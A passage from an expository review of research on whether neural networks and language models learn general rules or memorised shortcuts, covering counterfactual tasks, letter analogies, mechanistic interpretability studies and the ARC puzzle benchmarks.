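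These repairs do not seem to give a model one representation of a fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such training methods on four sets of reversal questions. Both methods worked only when training made the model predict the item it would later have to recall. The networks appeared to store the two directions as separate entries, which resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about "John as agent" and "John as patient". The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are from 2023 and are a poor guide to how often a current model fails such a question, but models still had to be trained in each direction as of April 2026.

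### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Nearly all the addition in web text is in base ten. A model that has learned the general procedure for addition should also add correctly in other bases, but one that has memorised sums will not. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to design 11 pairs of tasks, which they gave to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2.

The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base ten but 84 in base nine, because 5 + 8 makes one nine, which is carried, and four ones. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, guitars with unusual tunings, and drawings turned upside down. Each altered task came with an easier question to check whether the model had understood the new rule, such as which number comes next in base nine.

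The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 passed most of the checks, so it had generally understood the new rule. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap on addition problems but did not close it, and the last few examples helped little.

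Part of the gap may arise because the altered problems are harder. Addition in base eleven needs an extra digit, and a musician who knows a tune in one key may have to transpose it before naming a note in another. People might also do worse on the altered problems at first. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but expected them to succeed with enough time. They found that GPT-4 tended to do better on the altered version of a problem when it did better on the ordinary version. They concluded that the models used a mixture of general procedures and memorised answers.

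### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

One altered-rule task led to a longer dispute. In it, people see "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most answer "i j k m". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most problems of this kind, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

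GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet many times, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed it. They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. They compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 263 people recruited online. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On problems that required a further step, such as applying the pattern to doubled letters, both people and models did poorly with any alphabet.

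A second test used a text version of matrix puzzles, with digits in place of pictures. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, people's accuracy did not change, but the models' fell sharply. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference for people or models. The models had apparently learned something general about the patterns, but they depended on the usual layout.

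Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models can solve the new variants too. They let a model run code to help with steps such as counting positions in the alphabet, arguing that a model might work out the analogy and still miscount. Lewis and Mitchell had checked for miscounting by asking models for the letter just before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models were generally right. This check did not cover problems that skip letters, which require counting further.

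Results from the newest models have largely settled the practical question. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of these models 1,200 problems each from Webb's test, all in the same scrambled alphabet. Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used every second letter.

| | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
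|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues | – | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human score on the harder half. The hardest task for most models was finding and replacing one wrong letter in a sequence. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded only 3 per cent of the time when the sequence used every second letter. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 per cent on the easier half at its lowest reasoning setting, so additional reasoning explains some of its success but not most. Lewis and Mitchell had tested older models with simple prompts that did not ask for reasoning.

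GPT-5.4 can follow an unfamiliar letter order almost without error, so the drop in performance that Lewis and Mitchell measured was not a permanent limit of language models. Base-nine addition probably no longer gives such a model much trouble either, though letter strings don't test that directly. Performance still varies between models, and not every recent model succeeds on altered tasks.

### Carrying a grammar over to new words

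An, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* that training can store a grammar in a form that a model can use with other words. The failure to reverse facts therefore does not mean that training stores only particular sentences.

One study fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5 and GPT-2, on COGS, a task that involves translating sentences into formulas. The COGS training sentences had at most two levels of nesting, while the test sentences had up to 12 levels or used modifiers in new places. Before this fine-tuning, some of the models were trained on a language with the same grammar as COGS but entirely different words. Others were first trained on a control language that shared those new words but reversed the word order in the output grammar.

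| First round of training | T5 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Same grammar, other words | 71.9% | 47.9% |
| Other grammar | 16.0% | 8.1% |
| Same grammar, but starting from random weights | 6.7% | 6.8% |

The gain must come from the grammar, because the first language shared almost no words with the test and the control language brought no benefit. The first language allowed up to 12 levels of nesting, so the models had already trained on deeply nested sentences, though with different words. The transfer was much larger than McCoy and colleagues found between question formation and tense in small recurrent networks.

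The last row shows how much transfer depended on pretraining. Networks with random starting weights got over 98 per cent right on new examples from the first language, but almost none of that carried over to COGS. Even pretrained T5 came close to its best score on the first language 48,000 training steps before it came close to its best transfer to the second, so stopping early would again have hidden part of what the model could learn.

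### A model trained on primary-school text

In most of these studies, nobody knew exactly what was in the model's pretraining data. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty in *LittleLearner* by filtering a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens that fit the American curriculum from kindergarten to Grade 5, which children finish at about 11. They trained language models from scratch on this text, the largest with 5 billion weights, and matching control models on unfiltered text. The control model explains Schrödinger's cat as a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, while LittleLearner describes it as "a cat with two faces".

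Li and colleagues' filter was strict. It let through 2.5 per cent of 6,000 school passages above Grade 5 from another collection, and only three of those it let through clearly contained ideas beyond the curriculum. Because they knew the limits of the model's training text, they could test whether the usual ways of improving a model take it beyond that text.

| Change | Mathematics up to Grade 5 | Mathematics above Grade 5 |
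|---|---|---|
| Larger model (0.6 to 5 billion weights) | Large gains | Some gains in Grades 6 and 7, almost none in Grade 8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Clear gains | Small gains |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | Small gains | No gain |
| Explanations in the prompt | No gain | No gain |

The partial success in Grades 6 and 7 came on problems that still resemble primary-school arithmetic. Even with 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many problems as the control model. Worked examples made its answers shorter and more like the examples, but did not make them correct more often.

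With reinforcement learning, LittleLearner gained no more from practice questions of all grades than from primary-school questions alone, while the control model improved considerably on questions above Grade 5. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that a model already produces sometimes, so it helps little when the model almost never produces them. Li and colleagues call the overall pattern "elicitation, not acquisition", meaning that the added training and examples brought out what the model had learned from its text but added little to it.

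LittleLearner also did not build up its knowledge in the order children do. It was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although children need single-digit division to do multi-digit division.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given a few examples learns a new task or recognizes one from its training, and LittleLearner mostly does the latter. A larger model might do better, since in-context learning improves with size and 5 billion weights is small by current standards. LittleLearner also got much less teaching than a pupil entering Grade 6, who has months of lessons on the new material, while the model had only a few examples or a reward for right answers. For a closer comparison, Li and colleagues suggest continuing its training with text on one new topic, such as negative numbers, and measuring how much text it needs.

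## Looking inside networks for the rule they learned, 2022 to 2026

Even when researchers know exactly what a model has read, as they did with LittleLearner, they can tell two rules apart only by testing cases where the rules disagree, and somebody has to think of such a case first. CoPINet had already outscored people on RAVEN's matrix puzzles when researchers tested it without the puzzles.

A rule and a shortcut involve different computations even when they give the same answers. Identifying the computation might therefore show which one a network has learned before a new case reveals it. This is one motive for mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument to failures that no existing test covers. A good account of a model's internals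 should predict which inputs will cause failures, so that researchers can write tests for them.

Internal evidence can be ambiguous too. In an experiment by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, a classifier could identify the main auxiliary from the activity of LSTMs that mostly moved the other auxiliary, so a network can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Researchers therefore also change or remove part of the activity and check whether the answers change as their account predicts.

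### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until it had made about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it got nearly all of them right too. This delayed improvement is another example of grokking.

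The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, with *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

These give the angle of the sum. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles, so 120 and 7 have the same angle and the network needs no separate step to find the remainder. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

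With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. For 100 + 20, the table compares the right answer with one of these wrong answers, assuming all five frequencies count equally.

| Frequency *k* | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
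| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the error considerably, and removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

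Because they knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training with two measures. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when only the five frequencies contribute to its answers, and it falls as the algorithm develops. "Excluded loss" is the network's error on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from its computation, and it stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, then rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

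| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network thus memorised the training pairs, then learned the circular algorithm alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, and the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without that penalty or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

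For about 8,000 passes, the internal measures showed a rule developing while the test score showed no sign of it. This is the clearest case for looking inside networks. But Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have used these measures on a network whose solution they did not yet know. They also could not predict when the test score would jump.

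Networks also learn these sums in ways other than the circular algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms, and networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers.

### Heads that continue a pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes "induction heads", attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A comes up again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

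*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The earlier head adds information about the preceding word to each word's representation, so the representation of "sat" also records that it came after "cat". When "cat" appears again, the later head, called the induction head, finds this record and copies "sat". This is a simple form of learning from context, since the same steps work for a pair of words that never occurred together in training, as long as the pair appears earlier in the text.

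*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching these heads off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance at predicting artificial sequences, and made one with 3 billion much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads also take longer to develop when the training inputs are longer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time grows with the square of the input length in a simplified transformer, so doubling the length requires about four times as much training.

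Ordinary induction heads can't solve the problem that Marcus and colleagues set in 1999. After "ga ti ga, wo fe", the next syllable should be "wo". An induction head copies whatever followed the current syllable earlier in the sequence, but "fe" has not occurred before, so there is nothing to copy. The model has to learn from "ga ti ga" that the third syllable repeats the first, and apply that relation to the new syllables.

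### How a language model completes "wo fe"

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama3-70B, a language model with public weights. Each prompt had two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third missing its last item, all made of random words or word fragments. The model completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly.

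Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" connect the last item of each example to the earlier item it repeats, and represent the last item by its role, A or B. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role should come next. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the item with that role in the unfinished example, which the model then outputs.

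To test for the roles, they copied activity from one prompt into another. For example, "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga" both end in "ga", but the final "ga" repeats the first syllable in "ga ti ga" and the second in "ti ga ga". Copying the activity at the final "ga" from one prompt to the other shifted the model's answer towards the other rule. The activity must therefore represent the role as well as the syllable, because copying it would have changed nothing if it represented only the syllable.

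When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were largely distinct from the ordinary induction heads (the correlation between the two scores was 0.13).

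These findings count against the view that a network needs built-in symbols to follow such a rule. They also partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the model solved the task by developing something like symbols. These symbols were imperfect because the activity that represented a role also contained some information about the particular word, which may help explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. The study covered only one model and one very simple kind of rule, and most of its analyses used only prompts the model had answered correctly.

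### What makes the mechanism develop

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same patterns. When each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy, they measured its "flip rate", which is how often it switched to the other rule's answer when they replaced the average activity for one role with the average for the other.

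| Words in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

All these networks did well on ordinary test prompts, but those with few words and few rules did so without representing the roles in this way. With much longer training, the flip rate rose in the networks with small vocabularies too.

Li and Webb also made some words appear only as A in training and others only as B. Accuracy on prompts of the same kind stayed near 100 per cent, but when every word had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero. Networks trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when the researchers swapped the words' roles, but a larger vocabulary prevented this failure. Networks with similar scores can therefore differ inside and then respond differently to a new case, which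 is a premise of the argument for interpretability.

The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. In a second task, a small version of the problem of attaching items to roles, networks had to work out from an input such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" that the answer is "tall". Both designs learned to give each person and the matching trait a shared internal label. But the small transformers matched Llama only in their symbol abstraction heads, and they applied the rule to the unfinished example by a different method.

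### Comparing objects in pictures

Pretrained vision transformers can judge whether two objects are the same even when both are new to them. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) examined how they do this in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and "same" meant that shape and colour both matched. In a harder task, of a kind that children under six struggle with, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects in a picture showed the same relation. Models pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97 per cent on both tasks.

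In the first half of these networks, attention stays mostly within each object. These layers represent shape and colour separately, and the researchers could transplant one object's colour into another without affecting its shape. From about the middle layers onwards, attention runs between objects, and the networks compare them.

Lepori and colleagues tested how general the comparison is by inserting artificial colours and shapes into the network's activity. A fully abstract comparison would count any two identical patterns as the same. The network's comparison worked well for sums of familiar patterns, less well for blends of them, and not at all for random patterns. In the harder task, the CLIP network represented "same" and "different" as two directions in its activity, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair in the fifth layer made the network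 treat the pair as different, but this stopped working in deeper layers.

The most useful evidence came from repairing networks that had failed. Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from random weights and rewarded them either for separating colour from shape or for attending first within objects and then between them. The table shows their accuracy on shape-colour combinations absent from training.

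| Added to the training | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Separate colour and shape | 86.1% | 54.1% |
| Attention within objects, then between them | 92.3% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | 77.4% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Either change alone helped with one pair, but the harder task required both. The researchers based both changes on the internals of successful networks, so in this case they used interpretability to identify what the failing networks lacked. A network with both changes still got more than a fifth of the new two-pair combinations wrong.

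### Structure behind a correct output

A network can also produce the right output when its internal representations are badly organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the position of a point and returns its colour. Because every unit has an activity level at every point, the researchers could display each unit's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the image.

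Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the ones that drew them. The researchers trained the other by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the Picbreeder image. The Picbreeder network built the picture from regular parts, while the trained network had what they call a "fractured entangled representation". This means that several disconnected pieces represent one concept, and changing one feature also disturbs unrelated features. They compare it to a program full of copied code and special cases.

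Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models have the same problem, and that it may limit how well they generalise, create and continue learning. If a model represents arithmetic separately for physics and for calculus, an improvement in one would not carry over to the other. The study of reversed facts by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry offers some support, because models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. But the skull is weak evidence about generalisation, because each network draws only one picture and there are no new cases on which the untidy network could do worse. Kumar and colleagues present the wider claim as a hypothesis and do not suggest that gradient descent always produces untidy networks.

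### The parallelism score

Kumar and colleagues compared networks largely by eye. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used the parallelism score, a numerical measure from neuroscience. It shows whether changing one part of a task changes the activity in the same way regardless of the other parts.

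Each instruction in their task combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four rules about which finger to use, giving 64 combinations. One instruction might be to press with the left index finger if both stimuli are red. People practised four combinations that together used all 12 rules, then did the task in a brain scanner. They got 87.7 per cent right on practised combinations and 84.2 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

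Suppose the activity of a brain region or network layer consists of two numbers:

| | Red | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Either | (3, 1) | (3, 5) |

Changing "both" to "either" shifts the activity by (2, 0) when the sensory rule is "red" and by (2, 1) when it is "vertical". The parallelism score is the average cosine of the angle between such shifts, *vᵢ* and *vⱼ*, over all pairs of contexts:

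cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| · |vⱼ|)

The score here is 4/(2 · √5), or about 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly parallel. A learner that had never been trained on "either" with "vertical" could add the familiar shift (2, 0) to (1, 4) and get (3, 4), close to the right pattern. A high score means that each rule makes roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said of the parts of a sentence.

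In the brain regions with a statistically significant score, the average was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for finger rules. The shifts were more parallel than expected by chance but far from identical, although noise in brain scans would also lower the score.

Ito and colleagues then trained small networks. Without earlier training, a network got 23.3 per cent of trials right across the 64 combinations, no better than guessing. Training first on single rules raised this to only 31.5 per cent. Training on either single rules or pairs of rules raised the parallelism score, and when networks were trained on both, the score and the accuracy on the full task rose together. This fits the idea that parallel representations help with new combinations, but training could improve both the score and the accuracy without one causing the other.

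### Predicting orbits without the force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) doubted that a network's internals were the best place to look for the rule it had learned. Researchers can often read several different descriptions of a situation from the same internal activity, without learning which one the network uses. Vafa and colleagues proposed instead to retrain a model on small new tasks and observe how it generalizes from them to other cases.

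The board game Othello shows how this "inductive bias probe" works. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled sequences, and collect its predictions for others. They repeat this with many sets of labels. If the model represents the game by its boards, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different boards often should not. The two measures are

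R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R but a D of zero. The models in the study scored poorly at learning the board. They tended to group together positions with the same legal next moves, which were all they had needed to know in training.

In the best-known test, a transformer trained on simulated orbits accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then retrained it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly, and the formulas that best described its predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample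 of solar systems to another.

The model did not need to represent force to continue the orbits. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network trained only to continue an orbit can rely on the same kind of regularity. Hinton's family-tree network likewise had no unit for the sex of the person in the question, because its task did not require one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, so more data of the same kind did not help. The paper looks for the cause in the inductive biases that guide what a transformer learns.

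### Can internals predict a new case?

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li and colleagues tested whether a network's internals on familiar inputs reveal what it will do on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The training examples were consistent with two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

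| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes |
|)) | False | False | Yes |
|)( | True | False | No |

Every network got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. On strings where the rules conflict, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18 labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it often gives the wrong answer.

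The researchers then looked at attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, an attention head distinguished the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other places. The counting rule doesn't need this information, so they expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with the head followed the nesting rule on most of the conflicting strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that followed the nesting rule had the head, so its absence was weaker evidence of which rule a network followed.

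They also compared several ways of predicting which rule a network follows, using networks they had set aside. The score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction based on | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
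| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The number of layers and the penalty on large weights were better predictors of the rule a network had learned than internal evidence was, when other networks with the same settings were available. Internal evidence was the better predictor only for new settings, and even then it was often wrong.

The researchers repeated the test with 79 transformers trained to form English questions. In 59 of them, a head attended to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. The published figures imply that about 45 of these 59 followed the tree rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. The head therefore helps predict which rule a network learned, but about a quarter of predictions based on it would have been wrong.

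A feature that predicted the rule did not always help to carry it out. One common type of bracket head occurred mostly in networks that followed the nesting rule, yet flattening the attention in those networks made them follow the rule more often. In the question networks, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing. The effect of an intervention on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but often changed the answers on conflicting strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). An experiment that removes part of a network and finds no effect on familiar inputs may therefore miss that part's effect on unfamiliar ones.

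### From small networks to large models

In the bracket study, the researchers knew both candidate rules and could check their predictions on hundreds of networks. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model, and nobody has a list of the rules such a model might have learned for most of what it does. Nanda and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied to a single task.

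Neel Nanda's team later moved to problems where researchers can check whether interpretability helps with the safety of current models, as he describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Partial evidence, such as the bracket heads, can improve a prediction without explaining the whole network. But Victoria Li and colleagues expect such evidence to be harder to find in larger models, where a single attention head has a less distinct function. Li and Webb saw small networks change late in training from a statistical solution to one based on roles. They leave open whether large models, which train on mixed data and in several stages, go through the same change.

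## The ARC puzzles, from 2019 to December 2026

Researchers can also test a large model without knowing which rules it has already learned. They invent new rules, keep them secret and see whether the model can work them out. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles for this purpose called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. For five years it was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and nearly impossible for neural networks. By December 2026, AI systems had mastered ARC and its two harder successors.

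### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with data. A program may play chess better than any person and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

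skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. Priors are the part of the solution the system contained from the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, but one had ten times as much in priors and experience, that one is a tenth as intelligent by this measure.

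Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them through the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method exists for finding those. ARC is a practical substitute that limits experience to a few examples per puzzle and tries to limit priors to knowledge nearly everyone has.

### One puzzle

Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, then apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, and the rules use only basic concepts such as movement, counting and sameness, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

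The example below is invented and has a single row, whereas a real puzzle has a full grid. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 2 2 2 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 2 2 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 3 3 3 3 0 1 1 0 | 3 3 3 3 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 4 0 0 6 6 0 3 | 0 0 0 0 6 6 0 0 |
| Test | 5 5 5 0 0 8 0 7 | ? |

In the first example, the block of three 2s stays and the two single 1s disappear. In the second, the four 3s stay and the pair of 1s disappears. The rule "keep the largest block" fits all three examples and gives 5 5 5 0 0 0 0 0 for the test.

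The rule "keep the colour with the highest number" also fits all three, but it gives 0 0 0 0 0 8 0 0. Someone looking at coloured squares is unlikely to think of it, because the colours carry no numbers. A language model usually receives the grid as digits, so it could learn either rule. The examples don't show which rule is correct, just as "ga ti ga" and "li na li" didn't show whether the pattern was repetition or a list of syllables.

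### Searching through programs

The first public competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The best entries were mostly program searches, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). A program search tries combinations of basic grid operations, such as rotating, cropping, or removing all but the largest block, until one combination reproduces every "after" grid in the examples. It then runs that combination on the test grid.

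With 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of five. The 2020 winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, and scores rose only slowly in the next few years. Larger language models didn't help much at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024, despite far more training.

People did much better. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested more than 1,700 people, who solved an average of 76 per cent of the easier public puzzles and 64 per cent of the harder ones.

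### Training on the test puzzle

Test-time training produced the first large jump in scores. It updates a model's weights on the test problem's few examples before the model answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to a language model with 8 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on similar puzzles.

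A puzzle with three examples yields three practice problems, because the model can predict each "after" grid using the other two examples. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in total, and swapping colours produces many more. The model trains briefly on these, answers the test grid, and is reset to its original weights before the next puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues found that this raised accuracy up to sixfold over fine-tuning alone, reaching 53 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles.

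Besides adding data, the altered copies give the model an inductive bias against rules that depend on particular colours or directions. In the one-row puzzle, for example, swapping the colours changes which number is highest, so "keep the highest number" no longer fits the practice problems, while "keep the largest block" still does. People chose this bias because they knew how ARC puzzles usually work, and it would hinder the model on a puzzle whose rule does depend on colour.

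A foundation called ARC Prize began a yearly competition in 2024. That year, test-time training raised the best score on the competition's hidden puzzles from 33 to 55.5 per cent.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 did much better, scoring 75.7 per cent on hidden puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing. o3 was an early reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had trained it on about three quarters of the public training puzzles, so its training had covered the format, though the test rules were new. The version that OpenAI released the following April was a different model and scored 53 per cent with a medium amount of reasoning.

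### Whether the model found the intended rule

Different rules can produce the same correct grid, so in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3 and other models for their rule as well as their answer. They used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of deliberately easy puzzles grouped by the concept they test, such as "inside and outside". They judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

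When the grids came as text, the best models gave as many correct answers as people did. But their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did, and often relied on surface features of the grid. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply. The models still stated many correct rules, but often failed to apply them. Scoring only the answers therefore overestimated the models' ability with text and underestimated it with images.

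This is good evidence that models can earn part of a high ARC score through shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about how the models computed their answers, since a model's description of its rule may not match the computation it used. The models are also from 2025. Later systems mastered puzzles and games that leave less room for accidental rules, because these tasks combine several rules or last for many moves.

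### ARC-AGI-2 and the refinement loop

By the time o3 appeared, ARC Prize was preparing a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025. The original set became ARC-AGI-1. The designers removed every puzzle that a brute-force search could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. They also tested each puzzle on between two and ten people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without prior training could solve all of the puzzles. This applies to the group as a whole, but Case and Danger say most people could solve most puzzles, with a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

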